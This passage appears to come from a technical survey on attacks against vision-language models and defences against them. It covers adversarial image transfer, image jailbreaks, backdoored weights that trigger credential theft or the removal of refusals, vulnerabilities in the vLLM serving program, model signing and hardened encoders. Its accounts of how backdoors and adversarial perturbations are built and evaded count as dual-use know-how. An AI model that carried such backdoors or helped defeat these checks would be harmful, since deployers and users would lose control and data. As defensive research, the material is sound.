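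A stricter threshold would also lower the success rates for the August 2026 models. Their mean similarity score was 0.542, and 66.7 percent of pictures scored 0.5 or above. Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar results in Yuan and colleagues' test, with a mean score of 0.545 and 67.4 percent of pictures above 0.5. If the two sets of scores are distributed similarly, Jia and colleagues' attack would succeed on roughly 45 percent of pictures at a threshold of 0.7 and 5 percent at 0.9.

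Yuan and colleagues also counted how many of the target's main nouns, at most three per picture, appeared in the model's answer. On Claude Opus 4.6, 92 percent of answers contained at least one of these nouns, 76 percent contained most of them and 28 percent contained all of them. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 73, 52 and 20 percent. The attack often changes the main subject a model reports, but less often makes it describe the whole target scene. Changing the main subject could be enough to get a forbidden picture past a content filter or to mislabel a product, but not to plant an exact account number. Liu and Lao's attack almost never delivered an exact phrase.

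### Surrogates, budgets and targets

Image attacks transfer to closed models much better with several surrogates than with one. When Yuan and colleagues used one surrogate instead of three, the success rate fell to 6 percent on GPT-5.4, 23 percent on Claude Opus 4.6 and 14 percent on Gemini 3 Flash. An image computed on a single encoder can exploit that encoder's quirks, whereas an image that has to work on three relies more on properties they share. A closed model's encoder probably has some of these properties too, even though its weights are private.

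An attack that fits its surrogate too closely can transfer less well to other models. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed the final stage of an existing attack on models that match pictures with captions. The shortened attack separated pictures from captions slightly less in the surrogate's embedding space, but its success rate on a different model rose from 32.4 to 35.7 percent. A high success rate on the surrogate is therefore a poor guide to the danger for other models.

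The perturbation budget matters more. Yuan and colleagues tested 100 pairs on three commercial models, and mean success rose from 4.0 percent at 4/255 to 28.3 percent at 8/255, 60.0 percent at 16/255 and 80.0 percent at 32/255. On this evidence, an attacker limited to 4/255 would rarely succeed. Both teams report their main results at 16/255, where visibility varies with the attack method. Jia and colleagues measured image quality on only three example pictures, so the visibility of their changes across the full set remains uncertain.

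In these tests, resemblance between the original and target photographs had little effect on whether an attack succeeded. On the six older commercial models, the average CLIP similarity of the two photographs was 0.475 for successful attacks and 0.466 for failed ones. But the tests used random pairs, which seldom resemble each other closely, so choosing a target similar to the original could still make the attack easier.

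### Cleaning pictures before the model sees them

To try to destroy the perturbation while keeping the content, a provider can filter an image before encoding it. Jia and colleagues tested six such defences on the six older commercial models.

| Defence | What it does | Mean success of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | discards fine detail | 80.3% |
| Reduced colour depth | keeps 16 levels of each colour | 77.8% |
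| Total-variation minimisation | smooths differences between neighbouring pixels | 73.7% |
| ComDefend | compresses and rebuilds the picture with a neural network | 61.8% |
| Median filter | replaces each value with the middle value of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood | 60.5% |
| DISCO | re-estimates pixels from their surroundings with a neural network | 58.7% |

The median filter, which needs no training and takes a few lines of code, did about as well as the two neural networks. None of the six defenses stopped the attack on even half of the pictures.

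These rates come from only 100 pairs per model and are probably too high. Without a defence, the same attack on the same six models averaged 75.0 percent over 1,000 pairs, 10.5 points less than in the table. One likely reason is that Jia and colleagues chose the attack's settings based on 100-pair tests against these models, which tends to overstate the success rate of the chosen settings. The proportional reductions may be more reliable than the success rates themselves. DISCO removed 31 percent of the successes, which would lower 75.0 percent to about 51.

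Filters also help less as attacks improve. DISCO cut the successes of one earlier attack by 45 percent and those of the other by 53 percent. A provider that had tested its defences on those attacks would have overestimated its protection against the next one.

A light blur worked much better in Yuan and colleagues' tests, also on 100 pairs. It cut their attack's success rate from 82 to 29 percent on Claude Opus 4.6, from 55 to 22 percent on Gemini 3 Flash and from 43 to 3 percent on GPT-5.4. Jia and colleagues tried six defences but not blur, so it may or may not work on their attack. Yuan and colleagues found no clear effect from JPEG compression or from trimming the image's edges. Ren and colleagues likewise found that JPEG compression changed the success of four attacks on caption matching by less than 3 points, but those attacks also replace a word in the caption, which no image filter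 can undo.

None of these attacks was adaptive. An attacker who knows which filter a service uses can account for it when computing the perturbation on surrogate models, so the reductions are closer to a best case for the defender. The tests also measured only attack success. A filter that removes fine perturbations may also remove small print, so a service that reads documents would have to measure that loss before adopting one.

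### One picture against many models' refusals

A transferable image jailbreak has to make other models comply with harmful requests, not just change how they describe the image. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) looked for images that would do this for many different requests, including on models they had not used to compute the image. They used more than 40 open-weight models with different encoders, language models and training data, including 18 new ones that they released. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, scored how harmful and how useful the answers were.

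The attack images that Schaeffer and colleagues computed for a single model always worked on that model. They had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared an encoder or a language model with it. Refusal training made no difference to transfer. The team then tried three groups of eight models, computing each image against a whole group at once. These images worked on all eight models in their group and took about as many steps to find as an image for a single model, but they failed on every model outside the group.

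Attacks transferred to some extent between near-copies. Four models started from the same encoder, language model and projector, and differed only in how much training data they received. An image computed on the first raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 87.5 percent on the first model itself. Transfer was also limited when a single model was trained further. An image computed after one pass through the training data produced a score of about 40 percent on the same model after three passes, not far above the 30 percent that model scored without an attack. Computing the image on eight near-copies of the target brought the score close to its maximum, with one exception.

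That exception was a model trained in two stages. Developers often train the projector alone first and then together with the language model, but they can also train both together from the start. An image computed on the one-stage version did not transfer to the two-stage version, although both had started from identical parts. Attacking eight related models did not help either.

Attackers usually have difficulty finding a near-copy of a commercial model. It is easier if a company has adapted an open-weight model and kept the result private, because the public original closely resembles the company's version. Schaeffer and colleagues' results suggest that a little extra training would only partly protect such a company.

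Most other work from the period also suggests that image attacks transfer poorly between models. Schaeffer and colleagues report that Qi and colleagues' images made other models' answers more toxic but did not fully break their refusals. Bailey and colleagues, whose attacks had aims other than jailbreaking, failed to get transfer from a pair of models. Chen and colleagues separately confirmed that both attacks transfer poorly. Another study claimed transfer to open-weight models, but Schaeffer and colleagues point to key differences between its tests and their own.

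Schaeffer and colleagues report that serious efforts to find transferable image jailbreaks largely failed, but they explicitly do not claim that such jailbreaks are impossible. They also tested no commercial service, and their models are now two years old. The record of misdescription attacks is a reason to be cautious about their result. Two methods published in 2025 had average success rates of 0.1 and 0.6 percent on Jia and colleagues' six older commercial models, while a method from 2026 averaged 75.0 percent on the same pictures.

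### Why misdescriptions might transfer more easily

Although both kinds of attack change pixels and act through an encoder, one possible explanation for the difference is that training makes models respond similarly to ordinary pictures but allows their responses to other images to differ.

Two models can share an encoder E but have different projectors, P₁ and P₂, and different language models, g₁ and g₂. If both have learned to describe ordinary photographs, and Z is the embedding of such a photograph, then g₁(P₁(Z), T) and g₂(P₂(Z), T) will be similar answers. A misdescription attack moves the picture's embedding towards that of a real photograph, where the two models agree. An image jailbreak cannot use an ordinary photograph's embedding as its target, because ordinary photographs do not make models drop their refusals. The attacker has to find an unusual embedding that has this effect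 on g₁, and nothing in training ensures that g₂ responds to it in the same way.

Researchers describe this as a difference between input space and representation space. An attack in input space changes the model's input, such as words or recognisable picture content, which other models process in much the same way. An attack in representation space directly changes a model's internal numbers, whose meaning can be specific to that model. An image jailbreak changes pixels, but if it works by producing unusual embeddings, it should transfer as poorly as an attack on internal numbers.

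A toy calculation shows how this could produce Schaeffer and colleagues' results. Suppose 1,000 numbers in the embedding are always zero for ordinary pictures. Each model multiplies them by its own random weights, each either +1 or −1, and adds up the products. The higher the sum, the more readily the model complies with harmful requests. Training on ordinary pictures doesn't change these weights, because the numbers they multiply are zero.

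- To attack one model, the attacker sets each number equal to that model's weight. Every product is then 1, and the sum is 1,000.
- To attack eight models, the attacker adds their eight lists of weights. Each model's own list contributes 1,000 to its sum, and the other seven nearly cancel, typically leaving between −84 and +84.
- A ninth model has no list of its own in the total. Its sum is typically between −89 and +89.
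- A near-copy that shares 70 percent of its weights with a single attacked model gets 700 − 300 = 400.

An attack can therefore succeed on eight models at once, although the numbers are typically two to three times as large as for one model, and still fail on a ninth. Attacks transfer partially between near-copies. Attacking several near-copies of a target together helps because their individual differences cancel out, while the effects of the weights they share with the target add up.

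Real models are not linear, and the two-stage model is harder to explain. It started from the same parts as its relatives, so the account holds only if first training the projector alone changes the response to unusual embeddings more than extra data or further passes do. This is possible because the projector maps every image embedding into the language model. Schaeffer and colleagues observed that continued training changes a model's representations in ways that undermine transfer.

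There are also simpler explanations. A jailbreak image has to work for many requests and produce a whole harmful answer, whereas a misdescription only has to match one subject at a score of 0.5. The methods also differ in age and design. Removing either of two components from Jia and colleagues' attack lowered its success by 16 to 18 points, so a study that uses a weaker method can miss much of the possible transfer. Because the studies differ in all these ways, comparing them cannot isolate the cause. A direct test would compute both kinds of image on the same surrogates, with equally strong methods, and try them on the same targets. If the unusual-embeddings account is right, the misdescriptions would transfer between Schaeffer and colleagues' models but the jailbreaks would not.

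## Tampered model files and unsafe loading software

The attacks described so far leave the victim's model untouched. A deployer can also run into trouble before the first picture arrives, through the files it downloads or the software that runs them. This can happen in three ways, and a defence against one usually does nothing against the others:

- A model file runs code when software loads it. The damage is done at stage 2, before the model has answered any question.
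- The weights contain a backdoor. Loading them is harmless, and the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.
- The serving software has a flaw. The files are intact, but an outsider sends an input that crashes the server or takes control of it.

### Files that run code

Python programs often save data in a format called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these can include function calls. An attacker can insert a call to a function that runs a system command. When someone loads the file, the command runs immediately, with the same permissions as the program loading it. Developers have often distributed models in this format, and attackers have hidden executable payloads in model files, according to F5 Labs research summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

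Safer formats contain no such instructions. Safetensors, for example, stores a list of names, shapes and positions followed by the numbers themselves, so the file contains nothing for a program to execute. A deployer can also refuse pickle files altogether. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives this as an example of a policy. But a safe weight format does not help a deployer who also allows program files from the model's repository to run, as the quick-start command for Inkling does.

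F5 Labs warns against treating a repository's malware scan as a guarantee. Such a scan looks for code, such as a known malicious sequence or a call to a suspicious function. A backdoor in the weights consists of changed numbers among billions of others, and no single number is malicious. Analysts can turn a compiled program back into something readable, but *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* points out that no comparable method exists for weights. The post describes BadSeek, a backdoored coding model made by slightly changing the first layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. It also plots the difference between a normal model and a backdoored one, which gives no hint of what the change does. A model can therefore pass a scan and still behave maliciously, because a clean result means only that the scanner recognised no malicious code.

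### A backdoor in a coding agent

ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published on 6 October 2026, reports an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight text model from Alibaba. The security company retrained the model so that a chosen phrase made it issue a command to download and run a program. It then connected the model to Codex CLI, an OpenAI tool that lets a model run commands on a developer's computer. When the phrase appeared in a request, the model issued the command, and the downloaded program sent out the project's credentials.

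The model issued the command for all 50 test prompts that contained the phrase and chose the correct action for all 50 that did not. With only 50 prompts of each kind, either true rate could be as low as 94 percent. ProjectDiscovery says the project cost less than $50.

The model contained only the address of the harmful program. Whoever controls that address can replace the program months later without changing the model, so a test at the time of download can't show what the backdoor will do later. The attack worked only because software executed the model's command. If Codex had asked a person to approve each command, that person could have noticed the download, although the address was on a well-known domain and might have looked harmless.

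### A backdoor in 0.019 percent of a model

*BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) confined a backdoor to one component of a much larger text model. The model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 176 billion parameters and includes a memory table of about 51 billion learned numbers. Short sequences of tokens in the input select entries from this table. Other parameters convert the selected entries into a vector v and compute a gate α between 0 and 1. In simplified form, the model's internal state h then becomes h + αv.

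Fogel and colleagues changed only the 32.8 million parameters that convert and gate the entries, or 0.019 percent of the model, and left the table of entries as published. They wanted the model to answer harmful requests when a meaningless string appeared in the input, and to refuse them otherwise. They altered a separate copy of the model for each of two standard collections of harmful requests. The results table shows the share of requests that the model answered in each collection.

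| Model and input | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original model, trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The second row shows that the string alone does not confuse the model. A language model judged the answers, and a person who checked all 165 answers to triggered requests disagreed with only two of its verdicts. The rates are imprecise, with standard errors of 4.7 and 6.8 percentage points. On 100 ordinary factual questions, the altered model scored 84 percent and the original 87 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

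This backdoor would help an outsider who can type the string into the system, but not a malicious operator, who can remove the refusals directly. For deployers, it matters more that the backdoor changed only 0.02 percent of the model's parameters, so a check of the rest would have found nothing wrong.

The figure of about 0.02 percent comes from the test on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Help Net Security mentions that test separately and wrongly attributes the figure to the controlled experiment. In that experiment, on a model with 14.2 million parameters, the full attack changed about 1.9 percent.

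### Searching for the trigger

A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it by trying inputs. The trigger in the Qwen3.8-Flash-Next experiment was three capital letters, a hyphen and four digits. Even if the tester knew this pattern, there would be 26³ × 10⁴, or about 176 million, possible strings, and trying them all at one per second would take more than five years. If the tester knew only that the trigger was eight printable characters long, there would be 95⁸, or about 6.6 quadrillion, possible strings.

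Some backdoors are triggered by a concept rather than a fixed string. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes one in which the model recognises the concept from many small cues, so searching for a suspicious phrase finds nothing. Such triggers are harder to train because the model may learn the wrong cue. The author planted the same backdoor in five well-known models and reports the same outcome in each one validated.

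ProjectDiscovery claims that almost nothing companies run today would notice a backdoor like its own. The evidence supports this for tests on ordinary requests. Dedicated scanners may do better, because they can examine the model's internals and don't have to guess the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research on properties shared by backdoors in open-weight language models, and presented it as groundwork for a practical scanner. A scanner that deployers can rely on is still some way off, particularly for images, where the trigger need not be text.

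### A backdoored encoder inside a new model

Both experiments used text models, so any conclusion about vision encoders is an inference. The way developers reuse encoders supports part of that inference fairly well.

Suppose a supplier publishes E′, a tampered version of an encoder E. For ordinary pictures, E′(X) is almost the same as E(X), so the usual tests find no fault. For any picture that contains a small sticker t, E′ produces roughly the embedding of a picture X* that the supplier chose, such as an empty street. A developer then freezes E′ and trains a new projector P and language model g on ordinary pictures. Freezing leaves E′ exactly as it was, so for a picture with the sticker

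g(P(E′(X + t)), T) ≈ g(P(E(X*)), T).

The finished product describes an empty street. The supplier didn't need to know anything about P or g, and the backdoor works more reliably the better the product is at describing streets. The attacker also doesn't have to compute a perturbation for each picture, because the same sticker works every time.

A backdoor meant to switch off refusals would be less likely to survive, because it would have to rely on an unusual embedding, and the new projector and language model may respond to that embedding differently. Image jailbreaks may transfer poorly for the same reason.

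A controlled experiment by Fogel and colleagues indirectly supports the idea that one component's output can carry a backdoor. When they fed the tampered memory's outputs into an otherwise clean copy of the model, the attack succeeded on 96.6 percent of triggered inputs, the same rate as before. When they gave the tampered model clean memory outputs at the trigger, the success rate fell to 0.08 percent. However, they had trained the attack for this same clean model, so the experiment doesn't show that a backdoor survives in a newly trained one.

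Training the encoder further may not remove the backdoor. If one unit is active only when the sticker is present, training on ordinary pictures leaves its outgoing weights unchanged, as in the toy calculation of transfer between models. In real encoders the same units usually serve many purposes, so further training could weaken the backdoor by accident. The developer cannot easily check whether the backdoor remains, because that requires knowing the trigger.

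If a developer says that a model's frozen encoder is the public SigLIP, anyone can check it for tampering by comparing its weights with Google's original, array by array. Fogel and colleagues compared two complete model files this way and found exactly the six arrays they had changed. The comparison is inconclusive if the developer has trained the encoder further, and it can't expose a backdoor already in the original.

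### Flaws in the serving program vLLM

An outsider can attack a server even when the model's files are clean. vLLM accepts text and images, and can also accept embeddings the customer computed in advance. Bugs in the code that handles any of these inputs can expose the server.

*CVE-2025-62164*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in how vLLM handles embeddings sent in place of a text prompt. A customer can send them as a sparse array, which lists only the non-zero numbers and their positions, and vLLM expands the list into a full array. If the full array has 100 rows but the list puts a number in row 5,000, the software should reject it. PyTorch, which vLLM uses for this step, can check for this, but version 2.8.0 turned the check off by default. Without it, vLLM writes outside the memory reserved for the array, which can crash the server and may let an attacker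 run code on it.

The entry lists the flaw as patched in version 0.11.1, but that patch did not add the missing check. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-62164*, a security vendor's analysis, it disabled prompt and image embeddings by default. Servers with embeddings turned on remained exposed. *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), in OSV's open database of software flaws, records this problem and lists 0.13.0 as the fixed version. NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026) lists the same version for the flaw in multimodal embeddings. A deployer who had read only the first entry could have run 0.11.1 or 0.12.0 with embeddings enabled and believed the server was safe.

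In an earlier, simpler flaw, vLLM checked how many dimensions an array of image embeddings had, but not the size of each dimension. OSV's *CVE-2025-62372* describes the resulting crash in general terms. For example, if a model expected 729 embeddings of 2,048 numbers each, a customer could crash the server by sending 729 embeddings of 100 numbers each. The flaw affected even models that don't support such input. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019* suggests restricting access to trusted users or accepting only text, but notes that accepting only text defeats the purpose of a multimodal model.

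Pictures and videos can also be used to attack the server. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* describes how an invalid picture made vLLM return an error message that contained a memory address. Operating systems place programs at random positions in memory so that an attacker can't predict where to write, and this leak cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about 8. Combined with a flaw in the software that decodes JPEG 2000 images, the leak allowed an attacker to run commands on the server. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), the attack is delivered through a malicious video link, and a default vLLM installation requires no authentication.

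| Identifier | Hostile input | Worst reported effect | Affected vLLM versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-62372 | image embeddings of the wrong size | crash | 0.5.5 to before 0.11.1 |
| CVE-2025-62164 | malformed prompt embeddings | possible code execution | 0.10.2 to before 0.11.1; a full repair came in 0.13.0 |
| CVE-2026-56340 | malformed multimodal embeddings | crash, possible memory corruption | 0.10.2 to before 0.13.0 |
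| CVE-2026-22778 | invalid picture and malicious video | code execution | 0.8.3 to before 0.14.1 |

Version 0.14.1 therefore contains the fixes for all four. Other flaws affect only servers running certain models. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22773* reports that a single-pixel image could stop a server running models with the Idefics3 vision component. A request containing only embeddings could stop a server running Qwen2-VL or Qwen3-VL, according to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55514*. These examples don't show that vLLM is less secure than its competitors, because the number of published flaws also depends on how closely people examine the software.

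Accepting embeddings from customers is risky even in patched software. The embeddings bypass the encoder, so training it to resist altered images doesn't protect against them. The sender can also choose any embedding directly, without finding pixels that produce it.

### How signing works

A cryptographic signature lets a deployer check that a model is the one a particular publisher released. It relies on hashes, which are short values computed from a file's contents. With a good hash function, any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash.

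A hash used to identify an input has to cover everything that distinguishes it from other inputs. OSV's *GHSA-c65p-x677-fgj6* (2025) reports that vLLM identified pictures by a hash of their raw pixel values alone, without their width and height, so a picture of 30 by 100 pixels and one of 100 by 30 could have the same hash.

CoSAI describes a procedure for whole models, which works as follows:

1. The publisher computes a hash for each of the model's files, including weights and configuration.
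2. It collects the hashes in a list, the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.
4. The deployer checks the signature and decides whether it trusts the publisher it belongs to.
5. The deployer recomputes the hashes of the files on its own disk and compares them with the manifest. If any of them differs, it rejects the model.

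CoSAI recommends checking model files after the download and again just before loading, because someone could alter them in between. Fogel and colleagues built a verifier on this principle, and it accepted the original Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and rejected the backdoored copy.

Signing protects against a distributor altering a model only if the deployer checks the signature and knows whose to expect, although CoSAI claims that it eliminates this risk completely. A malicious distributor can remove the signature, or sign an altered copy under its own reassuring name. Even legitimate compression changes a model's weight files, so the original signature is no longer valid and whoever compressed the model has to sign the result. The deployer then has to trust that party as well.

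Signing is already practical for large collections. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI.

### A signed model with the publisher's own backdoor

Signing does not protect a deployer from a trusted publisher that plants a backdoor in its own model. The publisher computes the hashes from the backdoored files and signs the manifest with its genuine key, so the signature is valid and every hash matches. These checks confirm only that the deployer received the files the publisher meant to release. Fogel and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier can't detect a model that was malicious when its publisher signed it.

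Signing still has some value here, but only after someone has discovered the backdoor by other means. The signature ties the publisher to the file, so the publisher can't plausibly blame a mirror site. Other deployers can compare hashes to check whether they run the same file, and can stop trusting that publisher's other models. None of this helps the first victim. The prospect of exposure may deter a company with a reputation to lose, but is unlikely to deter someone who publishes under a throwaway name.

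CoSAI's framework also allows signed claims about how a publisher made a model and how the model scored on tests. A dishonest publisher can make claims that are false, or true but irrelevant. For example, ProjectDiscovery's model could have carried a truthful claim of perfect accuracy on 50 ordinary prompts. A claim about the training process is useful if someone else can check it, which is difficult when the developer doesn't publish the training data, as with Inkling.

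An honest publisher may also have a dishonest employee. CoSAI therefore recommends signing the model at the end of training and again at publication. If the employee alters the weights between the two signings, the hashes differ and the company can see that the weights changed. But if the employee plants a backdoor during training, both signatures cover the same backdoored weights and every check passes. The same happens if the company unknowingly builds its model on a tampered encoder.

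## Encoders trained to resist altered images

A valid signature shows that a deployer has the encoder its publisher released, but an outsider can still attack that encoder with altered pictures. One safeguard is to replace it with an encoder hardened by adversarial training. The developer trains this version on altered pictures so that small changes to the pixels move the embedding much less.

### The training objective

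The developer starts with two copies of a public encoder. One copy, E, stays frozen. The other, H, starts with the same weights and learns. For each training picture X, the procedure has two steps:

1. Find the change δ, within the budget ε, that pushes H(X + δ) furthest from E(X). The developer uses the attacker's own method for this, a series of small steps along the gradient.
2. Adjust the weights of H so that H(X + δ) moves back towards E(X).

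As a formula, the developer looks for the H that minimises

Σ_X max_{|δ| ≤ ε} ‖H(X + δ) − E(X)‖²

The squared double bars stand for squared distance. The maximum runs over all changes within the budget, and the sum runs over the training pictures. In the earlier toy example, the cat photograph had the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0), and an attack moved it to (0, 0.8, 0.6), which matched "a truck". That picture would add 0.64 + 0.04 + 0.36 = 1.04 to the sum. If training moved the embedding of the worst altered version to (0.7, 0.6, 0.2), the picture would add only 0.05 and would match "a cat" again.

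The same formula explains why H can replace E without any retraining of the language model. Changing nothing is one of the permitted changes, so the maximum can never be smaller than ‖H(X) − E(X)‖². A small maximum therefore keeps the embeddings of both the clean and the altered picture close to the original one, and

g(P(H(X + δ)), T) ≈ g(P(E(X)), T).

The projector P and the language model g receive nearly the numbers they learned to read.

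The sum cannot always reach zero. Suppose one picture shows a page with faint grey print, another shows the same page blank, and no pixel value differs by more than 2ε. A picture halfway between them lies within ε of both. H maps that picture to a single embedding, which cannot equal both E(print) and E(blank). The method therefore inevitably loses some faint detail, and it loses more as ε grows.

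### The first versions for CLIP

Mao and colleagues introduced adversarial training for CLIP in 2023 with a method called TeCoA, which trains the encoder to match altered ImageNet photographs to the captions of their correct classes. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, identified two problems with TeCoA. The training uses only the captions of ImageNet's classes, so the embeddings of other subjects can drift. It also compares the directions of embeddings but not their lengths. If training tripled every number in an embedding, CLIP would classify the picture as before, but a projector would receive numbers three times too large.

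Their own method, FARE, uses the objective above and needs no captions. Training took two passes through ImageNet and about 0.2 percent of the compute used to train CLIP. The table gives average accuracy on 13 classification datasets and the quality of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions for the COCO photograph collection. The caption score, CIDEr, measures agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100. In these tests, the attacker has all the weights.

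| Encoder (training ε) | Classification, clean | at 2/255 | at 4/255 | Captions, clean | at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 115.5 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% | 98.4 | 30.3 |
| FARE (2/255) | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% | 109.9 | 31.0 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% | 88.3 | 35.3 |
| FARE (4/255) | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% | 102.4 | 40.9 |

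FARE's main advantage was on clean pictures. Under attack the two methods were close in classification, though FARE did somewhat better on captions.

Both encoders did much better against attackers who wanted one exact sentence. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six target sentences on 25 pictures each, at 4/255. The attack succeeded all 150 times with the original CLIP and never with either encoder trained at 4/255, though with 150 attempts the true success rate could still be as high as 2 percent. An attacker could therefore still spoil LLaVA's captions, but a change of the same size could not make it print a chosen web address.

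### Newer objectives and larger training runs

FARE penalises a shift of the embedding equally in every direction, although some directions affect the match with captions more than others. TRAG, the method Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) present in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, measures how CLIP's text encoder responds to small variations in a caption and penalises shifts in the directions of that response more heavily. They trained a smaller CLIP model on ImageNet and tested it on 16 datasets, with the same ε in training and attack.

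| ε | FARE, clean | FARE, attacked | TRAG, clean | TRAG, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 61.9% | 38.7% | 63.7% | 44.4% |
| 2/255 | 57.1% | 29.3% | 59.6% | 35.1% |
| 3/255 | 52.5% | 22.8% | 56.4% | 28.1% |
| 4/255 | 47.7% | 17.9% | 54.6% | 22.2% |

The original model scored 65.6 percent on clean pictures and 0.35 percent under attack at 2/255. One of the 16 datasets is ImageNet, whose labels were used to train TRAG but not FARE. Excluding ImageNet, TRAG keeps most of its lead at 2/255, which shrinks from 2.5 to 1.7 points on clean pictures and from 5.8 to 5.0 under attack.

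Other successors add detailed captions to the training. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) does this, but in Cui and colleagues' test its method scored 56.1 percent on clean images and 29.9 percent on attacked ones, about the same as FARE. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues combine FARE's objective with a comparison between the correct caption and the most similar wrong one. Again replacing only the encoder, they report better results than earlier methods on classification, captioning and questions about pictures.

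Much larger gains have come from training on more data. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder from scratch on altered pictures from a collection of about a billion image-caption pairs. This took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. Their encoder, ΔCLIP, correctly classified 74.8 percent of clean ImageNet pictures and 60.0 percent under attack at 4/255. FARE scored 70.8 and 35.4 percent on the same test. ΔCLIP is also a larger model that takes more detailed pictures, so the comparison overstates the benefit of the training method.

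Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, made a fairer comparison using AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder with similar large-scale training that is the same size as the CLIP encoder in LLaVA. They trained a new LLaVA with each large-scale encoder and tested the models on image captioning (COCO) and questions about text in pictures (TextVQA). The columns marked "strong" give results under a more thorough attack.

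| Encoder | Captions, clean | 4/255 | 8/255, strong | Text questions, clean | 4/255 | 8/255, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.3 | 12.9 | 1.6 | 42.9% | 6.2% | 0% |
| FARE (4/255) | 108.7 | 67.2 | 17.9 | 31.0% | 15.5% | 5.7% |
| Small encoder, hardened on ImageNet only | 77.3 | 53.5 | 11.3 | 9.8% | 7.5% | 1.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 102.3 | 53.1 | 39.0% | 29.5% | 16.4% |
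| AdvXLCLIP-H (larger) | 122.7 | 109.7 | 57.2 | 42.3% | 32.1% | 17.8% |

Malik and colleagues attribute FARE's weaker results to its objective. They argue that requiring an encoder to stay close to CLIP's embeddings limits how robust it can become. The table doesn't establish this, because FARE was trained on ImageNet and the AdvXLCLIP encoders on a web-scale collection, so both the data and the objective differed. The small ImageNet encoder wasn't trained to stay close to CLIP's embeddings and still did worse than FARE. Training an encoder with FARE's objective on the web-scale data would separate the two explanations.

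A deployer can put FARE into an existing LLaVA, but has to retrain the projector and language model to use AdvXLCLIP.

Hardening the complete model did not make up for a weak encoder. When Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA on altered pictures with the original CLIP as its encoder, its average caption score on clean pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its score under the strong attack was zero. With AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, the same training raised the score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5. Wang, Xie and colleagues also found that this training failed with ordinary CLIP but succeeded with ΔCLIP. These results are discouraging for models such as Gemma 4 12B, which have no encoder to harden first, although these studies did not include one.

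### Measured robustness and certified bounds

An altered picture changes the model's decision if the shift it causes exceeds the decision margin. Suppose an encoder scores a photograph 0.80 for "dog" and 0.50 for "wolf" (invented numbers), a margin of 0.30. An attack that shifts the difference by 0.20 toward "wolf" leaves "dog" ahead by 0.10, but a shift of 0.90 puts "wolf" ahead by 0.60. Adversarial training is meant to reduce such shifts, in this example from 0.90 to 0.20.

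All the results so far measure the shift that a particular attack achieved, and a better attack may achieve more. For example, against LLaVA with the FARE encoder and a budget of 8/255, Malik and colleagues' ordinary attack left a caption score of 48.6, while their strong attack left 17.9. A certified bound, by contrast, is a proof that no change up to a given size can cause a shift larger than a stated value, including changes that nobody has tried.

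Randomized smoothing produces such proofs. In its basic form, the software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most frequent answer. If an attacker alters the picture slightly, its noisy copies have almost the same distribution as before, so only a limited share of the answers can change, however the attacker alters it. If "dog" led by too much for that share to overturn, the software still returns "dog".

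Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, apply the idea to embeddings by averaging them over the noisy copies. They certify that the averaged embedding of an altered picture keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the clean one, where 1 means the same direction. The guarantee holds up to the radius

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹(0.75)).

σ is the strength of the noise, and S is the average similarity between noisy and clean embeddings, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ at 0.5 and a hypothetical S of 0.95, R is 0.5 × (1.64 − 0.67), or about 0.49. The less noise changes an encoder's embeddings, the higher S is and the larger the radius. Xia and colleagues add one component that removes noise before the encoder and another that corrects the embedding afterwards. Together they raised CLIP's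 average radius from 0.101 to 0.455.

This radius is much smaller than it looks, because it limits the total change to the picture (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes), while ε limits each pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual in this field, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels that changes by 4/255 everywhere has a total change of

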